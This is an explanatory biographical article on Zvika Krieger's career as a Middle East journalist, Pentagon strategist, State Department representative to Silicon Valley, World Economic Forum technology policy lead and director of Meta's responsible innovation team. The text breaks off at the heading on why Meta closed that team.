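# Zvika Krieger: journalism, technology diplomacy and responsible innovation at Meta

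## Who is Zvika Krieger, and how did a journalist come to work on technology policy?

Zvika Krieger is an American rabbi and technology adviser. He was a Middle East journalist, a Pentagon strategist and a State Department official before he became director of responsible innovation at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. He was the State Department's first representative to Silicon Valley. He also helped lead the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, which brings governments and companies together to try out rules for new technologies.

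Governments and technology companies both try to work out what damage a new technology may do before it does it. Krieger has held jobs on both sides of that effort, which makes his career a useful way to see what the people in such jobs actually do, and how hard it is to tell whether the work has any effect. His posts, with the best dates available:

- Until about 2012: journalist at Newsweek, The New Republic, The Atlantic and elsewhere
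- About 2011 to 2012: senior vice president, Center for Middle East Peace, Washington
- 2012 or 2013 to 2014: adviser, then strategist, US Department of Defense
- Late 2014 to January 2016: director of the State Department's Strategy Lab, Washington
- January 2016 to at least January 2017: State Department representative to Silicon Valley
- After that, until early 2020: co-lead, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution
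- February 2020 to 2022: director of responsible innovation, Facebook (later Meta)
- Since 2022: spiritual leader of Chochmat HaLev, a Jewish community in Berkeley, California

Krieger's employers and hosts wrote most of the biographies behind this list. The biographies rarely give dates, so several of the years come from bylines and news reports. The least certain date is the end of his State Department job. *Zvika Krieger, Representative to Silicon Valley* (Krieger, 2017) is a broadcast interview he gave in that role on 30 January 2017. The biography in *Department of State* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2018) still listed him in the job in April 2018, but it was probably out of date, since the Center had posted the January 2017 interview eleven months late. The Berkeley date is more certain because Chochmat HaLev lists a sermon he gave there for the Jewish new year in 2022.

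Responsible innovation means looking for the harms a new technology may do to people and society while its makers are still designing it, and reducing them before launch. For example, if a company were designing a feature that shows users where their friends are, someone doing responsible innovation would ask whether a violent former partner could use it to follow someone. The designers might then leave location sharing off by default. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news of Krieger's hiring, Facebook wanted to deal with ethical issues earlier in design and engineering.

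Design thinking is a way of solving problems by studying users, making quick trial versions and revising them. In the State Department's *People to People* (2014), staff defined it as a creative process that keeps "the end user in mind from the outset". One of them, Amy Storrow, used it to plan an exhibit on diplomacy between ordinary people. She explained in Federal Times' *Sticky note strategy* (2016) that her team invented likely visitors, named them, and considered how each would react to an idea, deciding for example that Brad wouldn't care for one part of the museum but Kay would love it.

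Design thinking is a method that can serve any goal, including getting a harmful product to market faster. Responsible innovation is a goal, and pursuing it requires a method. Krieger learned design thinking years before his job title had anything to do with preventing harm.

### Yale, Cairo and the Middle East beat

Krieger comes from Los Angeles. He earned a bachelor's degree at Yale and studied Arabic at the American University in Cairo. His biographies list the same universities but different subjects for his Yale degree. The Atlantic's author page, *Zvika Krieger*, archived in autumn 2012, lists Middle East Studies, while a Stanford Law School speaker biography from his World Economic Forum years lists Political Science. He may have studied both.

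Krieger was Newsweek's Middle East correspondent, working from Egypt and Lebanon and covering most of the Arab world. He also held fellowships to study Egypt's Kifaya reform movement, Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood, how Palestinian refugee camps remember the past, and health conditions in Bombay's slums, among other subjects. The IBM Center biography lists awards from the Overseas Press Club and the Scripps Howard Foundation but doesn't give the articles or years, so the awards are hard to check.

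The Newsweek job is easier to confirm. In 2008 Krieger published a long report called "Desert Bloom" in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper for American academics (the year is from CollegeXpress' *Colleges with Campuses in the Persian Gulf*). His author note, reposted in Middle East Forum's *Desert Bloom*, describes him as a former Middle East correspondent for Newsweek and the Chronicle and a current editor at The New Republic, which confirms the New Republic job as well.

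"Desert Bloom" shows how Krieger worked as a reporter. It describes the attempt by the small oil states of the Persian Gulf to replace Cairo, Beirut and Baghdad as the intellectual centre of the Arab world. Krieger put their spending on culture and education at more than $20 billion a year and counted more than a dozen American universities opening branches there. He opened and closed with Toufic Mezher, an engineering professor at the American University of Beirut. Worn down by bombings, Mezher was leaving after sixteen years for a new institute in Abu Dhabi that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was helping to develop.

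Much of the article then covers people who thought the project would fail or do damage. Osama El-Ghazali Harb, an Egyptian political scientist, told him that "intellectuals and academics don't want to live in a mall". Karem Sakallah, a Palestinian engineer teaching in Qatar, said the Gulf states almost never give foreigners citizenship, and asked why a professor would commit fully to a country on those terms. Bernard Haykel of Princeton doubted that the rulers had thought through what an open society might do to them. Even the institute's own president, who was delighted with his recruiting, admitted that poorer Arab countries ran a heavy risk of brain drain and decline. Krieger didn't settle the argument, but he made sure the story included the people who stood to lose, which is roughly what he would later ask product teams to do.

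### The Atlantic and the Center for Middle East Peace

By 2012 Krieger was writing for The Atlantic while serving as senior vice president of the S. Daniel Abraham Center for Middle East Peace, a Washington group that works for a negotiated settlement between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Stanford Law School's biography, he also led the Center's relaunch.

Later biographies obscure the overlap. They mention the Center in one sentence and "almost a decade as a journalist" in another, so a reader would naturally assume that one job followed the other. The Atlantic's own page listed both posts together, as did the author note in The Tower's *Zvika Krieger*. His title has also changed. In 2012 The Atlantic called him a contributing editor who coordinated Middle East coverage. The biographies from his government and technology years mostly use "foreign policy correspondent", which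 sounds more like a staff reporter. The Tower did call him a correspondent at the time, so the later title has some basis, but it leaves out what The Atlantic disclosed to its readers, that he was writing about a conflict while working for an organisation with a position on it.

The main product of his double role was "Is Peace Possible?", an interactive website he created, which The Atlantic ran as a four-part series on the obstacles to a peace settlement. The last part dealt with Jerusalem. According to a notice from the University of Windsor (2011), whose researchers had developed one of the proposals, this part compared three ways of governing the Old City: dividing sovereignty, creating a special regime, or a hybrid.

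His articles from the following spring are more pointed. In "How to Evacuate 100,000 Israelis From the West Bank" he argued that a two-state solution, meaning a Palestinian state next to Israel, was still possible. He was answering the writer Robert Wright, who thought there were already too many settlers. Krieger's reply was that a new border could take in the great majority of them and still leave the Palestinians a viable, connected state. Wright objected that practical and political barriers stood in the way. Krieger thought the practical ones could be overcome, and The Atlantic's one-line summary has the rest of his answer: the plan would work "if only the political leadership could deliver it". That is a large condition, and it concedes a good part of Wright's case. (The excerpt in J Street's *How to Evacuate 100,000 Israelis From the West Bank* (2009) carries a date of June 2009, which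 can't be right. The Atlantic's list puts the article just after one on the Muslim Brotherhood fielding a presidential candidate in Egypt, which happened in 2012.)

The second article was reporting from Israel, where in May 2012 Krieger kept meeting right-wing opponents of the two-state solution who were pleased about the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that had begun in late 2010. They included former security officials and West Bank settlers. In the passage that Friday Lunch Club's *Lalaland Theories* (2012) quoted, their reasoning began with the claim that the Muslim Brotherhood was taking over Egypt and would soon be willing to annex Gaza, because its ally Hamas ran it. The forecast failed when the Egyptian army removed the Brotherhood from power in July 2013. Krieger was reporting his interviewees' forecast, and he found their reasoning surprising.

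The Atlantic's page lists twenty of his pieces, none of them about technology. Nineteen are about the Middle East and one is about an American breast cancer charity.

### The Pentagon

So Krieger's journalism did not lead him into technology policy, at least not through the subjects he covered. Years later, in an interview with Kustanowitz in *Not Your Bubbe's Rabbi*, he said the common thread was that "stodgy traditional organizations" kept bringing him in to shake things up. People often find such patterns in hindsight, but in the case of the Defense Department, press reports from the time largely match his account.

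He started there as an adviser to Ashton Carter, who was then deputy secretary of defense. Krieger still worked for The Atlantic in late September 2012, and Carter left the deputy's post in December 2013, so Krieger must have arrived between those dates. Lashinsky (2016) also reported that he had worked for Carter, in a Fortune column titled *What the State Department Can Learn from Silicon Valley*. Krieger then became a strategist ("senior strategist" in some versions) in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, covering climate change, Middle East strategy, policy innovation and emerging technology. Von Wendorff listed the same four subjects in *Innovation in Policy Lunch with Zvika Krieger*, a notice for a talk at Stanford.

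According to the IBM Center biography, he also contributed to the 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review, the strategy document that the Pentagon then had to send Congress every four years, and was a lead author of the department's Climate Change Adaptation Roadmap. Departments publish such papers under their own names, so the evidence for his role in them is the biography.

An assignment at the Pentagon changed the course of Krieger's career. According to his account in Federal Times' *Private sector strategies fuel State Department innovation lab* (2015), Carter wanted new ways of making strategy, and the department asked Krieger to study how private companies approached complex problems. He thought defence officials were comfortable with innovation in hardware such as fighter jets, lasers or drones, but that hardly anyone had asked how to be inventive about policy. He found design thinking in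 the private sector and came back convinced that people could learn it, saying that innovation "is not this fairy dust you sprinkle on projects".

Krieger came to technology policy indirectly. He first looked to the technology industry for working habits he could apply to problems like alliances and terrorism, and only later turned to the industry's products.

### The Strategy Lab

The State Department noticed and hired him to build a lab around the method. The Strategy Lab was in the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, the part of the department that works most closely with the Pentagon, and was about a year old in November 2015. Biographies credit him with creating and leading it. A smaller role appears in the notes to an early 2017 podcast, Aidpreneur's *Representing The U.S. Department Of State In Silicon Valley With Zvika Krieger*, which describe him as having helped to set up an innovation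 office of ten people.

Krieger set out the theory in GovLoop's *The Promise of Design Thinking*, an article for government staff that he and Stephanie Wade, who ran a similar lab at the federal personnel office, talked through with the site. It has five steps:

1. Empathise: decide whose needs you are trying to meet, and find out from those people what they want.
2. Define: state the problem as they see it, which is often not the problem the boss handed over.
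3. Ideate: brainstorm with as many different groups as possible.
4. Prototype: build a rough version quickly instead of waiting for a perfect one.
5. Test: put it in users' hands, collect complaints, and go round again.

Krieger called this "a concrete, linear, replicable way to drive innovation", though the fifth step makes it a loop.

Krieger began a session by choosing a small team of experts and people with a stake in the problem. He then added what he called "wild cards", people from outside the field who might have met a similar difficulty elsewhere. Everyone wrote ideas on sticky notes and put them on the wall. The notes were too small for bureaucratic prose, and they were unsigned, so an intern's idea looked the same as an ambassador's. The group sorted the notes into a strategy, which might call for technology but could just as well propose a new partnership, a new function in an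 office or a different way of buying things.

For a workshop on improving counterterrorism threat assessments, Krieger brought in staff from the economic, consular, and educational and cultural offices. They all worked in his department, so they were wild cards only in a mild sense. The lab also worked with outsiders, including the Rhode Island School of Design on climate change, and it brought officials together with technology experts and human rights groups to discuss security at sea. Other projects dealt with piracy off East Africa, a security plan for the Philippines, the campaign against ISIS, how the United States builds up partner countries' armed forces, and the future of NATO.

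The two Federal Times articles and the GovLoop piece rely heavily on interviews with Krieger and people running similar labs. None of them reports a policy that changed because of a Strategy Lab workshop, or compares the lab's strategies with ones made the ordinary way. The lab was young, and it is difficult to measure whether a counter-piracy plan has improved. Another lab, Wade's, had a similar problem. Federal Times reported that in March 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Wade's lab had not set consistent performance targets for judging its projects.

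The method is also harder to apply outside product design. A company testing an app can give it to the people who will use it. It is much less clear who the user of a counter-piracy strategy is (the navy, the shipping companies, the people living on the coast?) or how that person could try a rough version. Another State Department lab, the Collaboratory, at least named US embassies as the users of one of its education projects. The accounts of Krieger's lab contain plenty about the brainstorming but very little about the first and last of his five steps.

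Inside government, the objections were more basic. Josh Marcuse, who led similar work at the Pentagon, told Federal Times that there was "a lot of resistance" and that some officials refused to take part. Krieger thought support from the top was vital. To win over nervous managers, he suggested holding a "failathon", where project leaders from outside would explain how their failures had led to something useful.

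Krieger soon had the support of Antony Blinken, the deputy secretary of state, who wanted a local presence among the technology companies. By the time Lashinsky wrote about it on 1 February 2016, Krieger had moved to California to set one up.

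## What did he do for the State Department in Silicon Valley and for the World Economic Forum?

Krieger explained the post's origin in an interview for Nextgov's *State Department's One-Man Mission to Scout Silicon Valley* in December 2016, almost a year after he arrived. He said Blinken thought that big technology companies were affecting foreign policy more than most of the countries where the United States had a full embassy, yet no American diplomat had the job of getting to know them. Blinken himself gave Lashinsky a more modest reason, saying he wanted to know "what's coming around the corner", from tools for monitoring arms control to ways of teaching young refugees.

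Krieger's full title was Representative to Silicon Valley and Senior Advisor for Technology and Innovation, according to the notes to his January 2017 broadcast. Reporters liked to call him an ambassador, but he worked alone, without a formal office, and at first only on a one-year trial.

Krieger kept a low profile deliberately. Other agencies had opened offices in the area with speeches by cabinet secretaries, and he thought the fanfare had raised expectations far too high in a place where a newcomer has little time to prove useful. So he started "in stealth mode", with instructions to find out whether the department should be there at all and whether any company would want to work with it. He also had no budget. The Defense and Homeland Security departments were looking for start-ups to give contracts to, but the State Department had no money for expensive technology and could instead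 offer contacts, credibility and knowledge of the problems.

### How the refugee projects worked

Krieger started with problems the State Department already worked on. His four priorities for 2016 were refugees, nuclear proliferation, clean energy and climate change, and violent extremism. He then used the department's name to bring companies and specialists together. At a Stanford workshop in January 2016, for example, company staff met the International Rescue Committee, the UN refugee agency and the Middle East Children's Institute. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya helped with the invitations. According to Lashinsky, one topic was how distance learning could help displaced children.

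The department then told the companies where its field staff saw openings, and checked the companies' ideas against the staff's experience. Each company picked the solution it was best suited to carry out. Krieger helped find partners for it, and after that, he told Nextgov, "we get out of the way".

By the end of the year he could cite three refugee projects. Airbnb was working out how its home-rental platform could support resettlement. Google was building educational resources for refugee children, and Krieger spoke of tens of thousands of its Chromebook laptops for camps in Europe. Coursera, which sells online courses, had opened them to refugees, and more than 1,000 had earned certificates they could show employers.

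These are Krieger's own figures. He said the department could show a "direct correlation" between his outreach and results in the field, but judging that would require knowing what Coursera would have done without him, and whether the certificates led to jobs. His method may well be sensible, but it makes this especially difficult because it leaves little trace of who did the work. He didn't insist on the State Department's name appearing on a project, because many companies were reluctant to work with government, and his last step was to withdraw.

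### Bots, trolls and AI in 2016

Part of Krieger's job was to watch for technologies that would later matter to diplomats. He named three areas to Nextgov: digital currencies and blockchain (a shared record of transactions that no single party controls), gene editing, and AI. He listed disinformation and the future of work under AI.

He said that disinformation about the United States and its motives was already widespread, and that bots and trolls were starting to disrupt elections around the world and undermine governance. He asked whether the United States should build bots of its own, "fight fire with fire", or ignore the problem, and he left the question open. In the published interview, which Nextgov had shortened, he discussed only government responses and not what social media companies might change in their own products, a subject much closer to his later work at Facebook.

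### Hacking for Diplomacy

In autumn 2016 Krieger helped teach Hacking for Diplomacy, a Stanford course in which teams of three to five students had ten weeks to work on a State Department problem. The course used a method that the entrepreneur Steve Blank had created. The other teachers were Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist who had been deputy to the US ambassador to the United Nations; Joe Felter, a retired army colonel; and Steve Weinstein, chief executive of MovieLabs.

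The method comes from business start-ups and resembles the design thinking Krieger had used in Washington, but with more emphasis on interviews. Its first principle is that any proposed solution begins as a set of untested guesses, as Felter explained in *Class examines diplomacy, global challenges*, an article from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre. Students wrote their guesses, including who would benefit and what the team could offer them, in nine boxes on a single page. They interviewed at least ten people a week, showed them rough versions of a product, and changed course when a guess proved wrong. Each week they defended their progress before the teachers, who interrupted from the back row. Krieger and Jeremy Weinstein also guided them through the department's organisation chart, and Blank reported that some of them badly needed this help. Several teams found that State Department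 offices disagreed about what the problem was, or about whether students should be working on it.

One team, Exodus, took on the coordination of governments, charities and businesses helping Syrian refugees. Katie Joseff, a biology student on the team, had expected to find an easy technological fix. After more than 100 interviews the team had learned that developers had already made some 200 apps for the refugee crisis and that only two were in use, she told the Los Angeles Times for *These Stanford students are hacking the government*. Charities already had ways to reach refugees, and much of their data was too sensitive to share. (The projects Krieger described at least avoided one cause of this waste, since Airbnb, Google and Coursera were adapting products that people already used.)

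Exodus then spent weeks trying to match companies that wanted to help with charities in the field, which was more or less Krieger's own job. The team dropped the idea after finding that others were already doing it. In the ninth week, the students settled on a chatbot in Facebook's Messenger that would use information from a network of charities to answer refugees' questions, such as where to get clothing. According to Blank's *The Innovation Insurgency Gets Educated*, a very basic version was running by the final class, and the UN refugee agency was interested in trying an Arabic one, probably starting in Jordan. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the team ran out of time to develop its tool. Both accounts can be true if a rough demonstration doesn't count as a developed tool. Blank's is more favorable, since he taught the course and Julie Makinen, the journalist who wrote that part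 of his account, was coaching the students.

Another team, Space Evaders, gave up on tracking space junk and proposed rating satellites before launch by how much debris they could create. The proposal applied the reasoning behind responsible innovation to satellites. Pablo Quintanilla, a Salesforce policy manager who mentored the team, thought the mathematics was "probably the easy part" and wondered who in the space business would adopt the rating.

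John Kerry, then secretary of state, visited in October. When a student asked whether any of their work would be used, he promised that the department would adopt a workable solution and said the students had a fast track because they knew Krieger. The teachers were more cautious. Krieger told Makinen that he went back and forth between excitement and trying to keep his colleagues' expectations realistic. The department had far less money than the Pentagon, and its officials seldom thought about technology. Jeremy Weinstein said ten weeks was very short for any meaningful impact, and that officials would need "political cover" from the next administration to keep experimenting.

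### After the 2016 election

In February 2016, Lashinsky had approved of the effort but found it unclear how much the department could accomplish, especially as Blinken would leave office with President Obama in less than a year. By December, the post had resources and a place on the department's organisation chart, and Krieger was looking into a physical office. He told Nextgov that he had "to be optimistic" about the incoming Trump administration because the new president was a businessman, but that it was too early to tell.

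Lashinsky was right to worry about the timing. In 2017 the Trump administration dismantled the State Department office that coordinated cyber issues, according to Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor*. Other countries moved ahead, including Denmark, which created its own ambassador to Silicon Valley. Danish diplomats had attended the final student presentations at Stanford. The United States opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, and its first cyber ambassador, the former technology executive Nathaniel Fick, started work that September.

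The new bureau was set up mainly to deal with other governments on issues such as hacking, 5G standards and internet freedom. Krieger had dealt with companies, so the bureau wasn't a revival of his post. Axios doesn't mention his post in its account of those years, but it did warn that a later administration could close the bureau too, because a bill to protect it was still pending in the Senate.

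### The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

Krieger's next employer, the World Economic Forum, is a Swiss-based organisation that hosts politicians and executives at Davos every January. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, calls the upheaval he expects from technologies such as AI, robotics and gene editing the "fourth industrial revolution". The Forum opened the Centre in San Francisco in March 2017 to increase the benefits of these technologies and reduce their risks. Cheney (2017) reported in *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* that speakers at the opening wanted less talk and more action.

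In practice, a government would agree to try new rules for a technology, and the Centre's staff would help draft them in consultation with companies and outside experts. If the government adopted the rules, the Centre would write up the experience as a guide for other countries.

Sources disagree about Krieger's rank, but the safest description for 2018 and 2019 is that he headed technology policy and partnerships while Murat Sönmez headed the Centre. Some sources credit Krieger with creating or leading the Centre, but Sönmez was its founding head and held the post until 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Murat Sonmez*. Krieger was speaking for the Centre by January 2018. He signed a Forum publication as Head of Technology Policy and Partnerships that December, and had nearly the same title when Cunningham interviewed him in 2019 for *How will the Lightning Fast Speed of Technology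 Innovation Strike Society?*. The claim that he "co-leads" the Centre comes from an undated Stanford Law School biography and may only mean that he belonged to the leadership team, which is how Digital Mindfulness' *Emerging Tech & Responsible Innovation with Zvika Krieger* later described him.

A biography on the World Economic Forum's site, written after he had moved to Facebook, goes further, saying he "launched" centres in 13 countries. It doesn't name the countries or explain what launching involved. The national centres are independent bodies, so he presumably negotiated with the hosts and helped them get started, which would fit a head of partnerships.

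The network grew while he was there, reaching China, India and Japan by 2019. The World Economic Forum announced a centre in Saudi Arabia in *Building Emerging Technology Governance Key to Realizing Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030* (2019), and the centre chose AI, blockchain, data policy, connected devices and mobility as its first subjects. The network has continued since he left, and the World Economic Forum's *4IR Network 2024-2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists centres in Rwanda, Malaysia, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, among others.

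### Drone rules in Rwanda

The Centre's best-known early pilot was in Rwanda, and Krieger spoke for it publicly. He told Face2Face Africa in January 2018 that the Rwandans "came to us" and asked for "the most enabling, well-designed policy".

The Californian company Zipline had been flying blood to rural Rwandan hospitals by drone since 2016. A drone could make a four-hour ambulance trip in 45 minutes. In 2017 the government wanted to let other companies fly drones and to allow other uses, and it asked the Centre to help with the rules. Most countries then required an operator to keep a drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. Approval of particular aircraft was also slow. By the time Amazon got clearance for one drone, its engineers were already several versions ahead, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*.

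Rwanda adopted performance-based regulation, in which the government sets a safety standard for a mission and the operator has to show how it will meet it. For example, a company that wanted to carry vaccines over a town would have to show that the flight was safe enough for the people below, but could choose its own aircraft and equipment. Rwanda approved the rules in January 2018 and was the first country to apply the approach to all drones.

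Krieger co-signed the preface to the guide that followed, the World Economic Forum's *Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit* (2018). It says Rwanda's drone rules led to more drone flights and more Rwandan companies in the business, and were expected to let Zipline extend blood deliveries to 95% of the country. The Forum went on to work with 11 other countries, according to its *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*, which quotes a Tanzanian aviation official who was using Rwanda's rules as a model.

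The pilot produced a law, which is more than anyone has documented for the Strategy Lab. But the most impressive benefits came before the law. Zipline had made about 3,000 deliveries by the time Rwanda announced the new rules, so the lives saved up to then are evidence of the value of drones but not of the regulation. The evidence for the regulation is the growth that followed, as reported by the Forum, which helped write the rules. It is unclear whether the model would work in other countries. Tanzania has also closed down airspace to drones, and Zipline's success depended on unusually complete control of the ground and air by Rwanda's security services, according to research summarised in dronenews.africa's *Drone technology and the law in Rwanda, Tanzania*.

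The preface also criticized governments for holding drones back by failing to update old rules. So in this project, Krieger was mainly trying to get a useful technology into wider use, and harms such as collisions and spying were problems to manage in the process. The toolkit does take these harms seriously. It recommends inspections and early contact with security agencies and people worried about privacy, and describes how Zipline showed Rwandans that its drones were not filming them.

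### Should companies help write the rules?

The main objection to the Forum's approach is that it lets companies help write the rules they will have to follow. Twenty-three private companies and ten civil aviation authorities contributed to the drone toolkit. The Forum's project on responsible technology had a similar mix. Quintanilla, the mentor from the Stanford course, was among those who spoke for the project in Modern Diplomacy's *How to Design Responsible Technology* (2019), while both a Forum fellow and a director at Salesforce.

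Such an arrangement can favour some companies over others, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The toolkit recommends "regulatory sandboxes", limited areas where companies may test things that the ordinary rules forbid, and gives Malawi's drone corridor as an example. *Drones Development and Discovery* (2020), an article in a Georgetown University journal, acknowledges the value of these experiments but warns that access can become a privilege for whoever lobbies best. The research summarised by dronenews.africa found that Zipline used its early operations in Rwanda to prove itself and cement a monopoly position, which then attracted more private investment.

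The Forum answers that technology moves too fast for officials to regulate it alone, and that companies are only one of the groups involved, together with governments, civil society and academics. Rwanda's experience gives this some support. Its civil aviation authority needed to know what drones could do, and the government still set the safety standard and approved the final rules. But taking part is much less of a burden for a large company than for a small charity, a difference the Forum's answer doesn't address. The checks on the results have a similar weakness. The toolkit praises Rwanda for keeping data on flights, incidents, lives improved and local jobs, but Zipline was one of the three bodies keeping the data, and an independent audit would have been more convincing.

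### Reasons for optimism about 2020

The World Economic Forum lists *9 reasons to be optimistic about tech in 2020* under Krieger's name, although his colleagues signed the nine reasons. According to the introduction, some of the most hyped technologies would "reach full maturity" that year and help with problems from education to health.

Three of the nine reasons are about medicine. Lynsey Chediak, who worked on precision medicine, was born with her joints bent tightly together and first walked at 16, after early genetic tests helped doctors find the cause. She hoped genomics would do the same for the 475 million people with rare diseases. Other colleagues expected chatbots to answer patients' questions and AI to read medical scans. The remaining six reasons:

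- evacuation advice for each person in a flood or typhoon
- AI that adapts lessons to children with learning disabilities
- online legal help for people who can't get a lawyer
- blockchain records that show where a product came from
- cheaper and cleaner trade through digital payments and 5G
- blockchain for small farmers and for villages that trade solar power

A few contributors warned about privacy, errors in diagnosis or the need for rules, but most of the article is about benefits. At least one prediction was also too optimistic about timing, since chatbots that could discuss almost anything reached the general public only in late 2022, with ChatGPT. Krieger left the Forum in early 2020 for a job at Facebook that started with considering what could go wrong.

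## What did his team do at Meta, and why was it closed?

Facebook hired Krieger in February 2020, after years of dealing with problems in products that billions of people were already using. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, had told developers that the company had learned painful lessons and had to think about misuse "with every new thing we build", according to Axios's report on the hiring. Krieger's job was to help product teams consider misuse while they could still change their designs, and to oversee training on the subject.

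Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, set up the team in 2018, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), and Krieger reported to her. He has been described as Facebook's "first-ever" director of responsible innovation, but that can only mean he was the first to hold the title. Even that is hard to confirm, since Axios called him only the new director of a team that was "not new" but was growing in size and importance.

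The team had around two dozen people, including engineers and ethics experts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Taylor. Krieger said his colleagues had backgrounds in fields including anthropology, neuroscience, human rights and law.

### How the team worked

Stewart compared the team to a general practitioner, who looks at the whole patient, tries to prevent illness and refers difficult cases to specialists. Facebook already had specialists in areas such as privacy and harmful content. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, described how a typical project went:

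1. Early in the design, a product team came to the Responsible Innovation team, either during office hours or for something more formal, such as a Foresight Workshop. A workshop might bring in a filmmaker, a philosopher, an artist and an academic, alongside people the product could affect.
2. Over time, the two teams worked out which of the ten Responsible Innovation Dimensions mattered most for the project.
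3. The Responsible Innovation team called in the specialists for those Dimensions. It also consulted outside experts and an Inclusive Product Council, where employees commented on new products from their own experience.
4. Together they looked for possible harms and planned how to reduce them. They considered long-term effects, people who might misuse the product to hurt others, and communities that might have a bad experience with it by accident.
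5. If they ran into a dilemma, the Responsible Innovation team helped the product team question its assumptions about who would be affected, and set criteria that it could apply to later decisions too.

The guest list resembles the one at Krieger's Strategy Lab, where he invited "wild cards" from outside the field. But Facebook's outsiders were further removed from the field, and some were people who might get hurt. Accounts of the lab hardly mention such people.

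The ten Dimensions that Stewart named were safety, well-being, voice, autonomy, privacy and data protection, fairness and inclusion, civic engagement, constructive discourse, environmental sustainability and economic security. The team started from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Sustainable Development Goals, then consulted ethicists and specialists in civil and human rights. Other parts of Facebook used the list to plan products and write their own principles.

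A list like this helps people notice values they might otherwise forget, but it doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Stewart (2021) accepted this in *Problems versus dilemmas*. She wrote that some difficulties are simply problems. For example, deaf people can't follow the sound in a video, and captions fix that with almost no downside for anyone else. A dilemma has no such solution. When the pandemic began, there was a surge on WhatsApp in messages that had been forwarded many times. Many contained misinformation, but many others contained health advice or words of comfort. WhatsApp limited forwarding, which put safety ahead of people's ability to share.

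When teams faced a dilemma, Stewart wanted them to name the values at stake, agree on how they would decide, and share the decision and their reasons as openly as possible. Her examples identify the values well but contain much less detail about the criteria the teams used or the options they rejected, so an outsider can't really judge whether the process led to better decisions.

### Should Facebook build it at all?

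Krieger mainly wanted to reach product teams early enough to ask whether they should build the product at all. If someone wanted an ethics check a week before launch, he said on a World Economic Forum panel in 2021, "that's not a real engagement". (The moderator wrote up the panel in Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud*.) By then a team has usually spent its budget and promised a date, so it can make only small changes.

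Krieger said that having teams think about harms early "often saves them time down the road", despite the worry that it would slow everyone down. He said the worst outcome was to discover a harm after launch.

An older case shows what he meant. In *Able, allowed, should*, a 2018 talk published on the company's design site (Margaret S., 2018), Stewart described women in India who wanted to post profile photos on Facebook but feared that strangers would download them and use them for stalking or harassment. Facebook added an optional guard, and its visual cue alone made other people 75% less likely to copy a picture. On Android phones, the guard also blocked screenshots. Stewart was pleased with the result but said Facebook needed to get better at having such protections ready before launch.

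This is a good argument for acting early on harms that the company will have to fix sooner or later. It is weaker for harms that nobody traces back to the product, or that fall on people who can't make Facebook respond, because skipping the question really is faster in those cases. Krieger also had a broader argument based on the company's self-interest. The description of a podcast he joined, *The Case for Pro-Human Tech and How We Get There* (2021), mentions a discussion of how products' effects on society are "an existential risk" for companies like Facebook. That argument may not be very persuasive to a manager who has to launch a product next month.

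### COVID-19, dating and a label for Black-owned shops

Early in the pandemic, the team wrote guidance for anyone at Facebook designing a product related to COVID-19. The team asked them to consider misinformation about the virus, whether profiteers could exploit a tool, and whether a feature might seem offensive or insensitive. For example, a hypothetical team designing a feature for neighbours to offer each other masks would have to consider whether sellers could use it to charge outrageous prices, whether false claims about masks would spread through it, and whether a cheerful design would upset someone with a relative in intensive care.

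Guidance takes little effort to provide, and it reaches teams that would never book a workshop. But Stewart didn't say how many teams used it or what they changed.

The Responsible Innovation team advised Facebook Dating not to include a race filter, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, which took the example from the Journal. Such a filter would let users exclude whole racial groups without seeing a single profile. The paper *A qualitative, network-centric method for modeling socio-technical systems* also lists removing such filters among the possible ways for platforms to increase social equality.

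The dating app Hinge makes a serious case for its ethnicity preference. It argues that people of colour may want a partner who shares their background, and that without the option they have to search through a majority who don't. So leaving out the filter to protect people of colour can make dating harder for some of them. In the team's own terms, autonomy conflicts with fairness and inclusion, and fairness may be a reason both to include the filter and to leave it out.

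I would treat this as the clearest reported case of the team trying to keep a feature out of a product.

However, the published accounts don't include the team's reasoning. Facebook Dating launched in the United States in September 2019, so the team may have given the advice before Krieger arrived.

Stewart gave a more detailed example from Instagram, which wanted to let Black-owned businesses in the United States label themselves "Black-owned" on their profiles and product pages. The label could attract customers, but it could also help racists find people to harass. The Instagram team worked with the Responsible Innovation team, interviewed business owners and consulted outside experts before adding protections. Stewart didn't describe the protections or say how much harassment the businesses later received.

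### Could the team stop a launch?

Nothing published suggests that it could. Stewart wrote that the team would "help", "support" and "assist" product teams, and that other teams, working on topics like privacy and safety, reviewed products before launch.

Those reviewers did have power. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that, until 2025, Facebook's product teams couldn't release an update to billions of users without risk assessors' approval. Privacy reviews also had legal backing, because the company had been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, since 2012. No one has described comparable backing for Krieger's team. A product manager could apparently ignore the team's advice and still launch, as long as the other reviewers agreed.

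Because Krieger's team couldn't veto ideas, people may have been more willing to bring it unfinished ones. Krieger was also trying hard to show that the team wasn't a roadblock. The drawback of having no veto is that the teams with the riskiest ideas could stay away.

The anthropologist Sally Applin and the technology ethicist Catherine Flick made a related criticism of Project Aria, Facebook's research glasses, which recorded the wearer's surroundings. They studied the responsible innovation principles that Reality Labs, the company's headset and glasses division, had developed using the Dimensions. They argued, in the abstract quoted in Voices of VR's *Critiquing Facebook's Responsible Innovation Principles*, that the principles left no room for ending the project if ethical problems came up, and that the problems already visible were reason enough to stop. Krieger may have asked in private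 whether Facebook should build the glasses. But the examples that Stewart and the press gave are all of features that Facebook changed or was advised to leave out, not of whole products that it dropped.

### Why Meta closed the team

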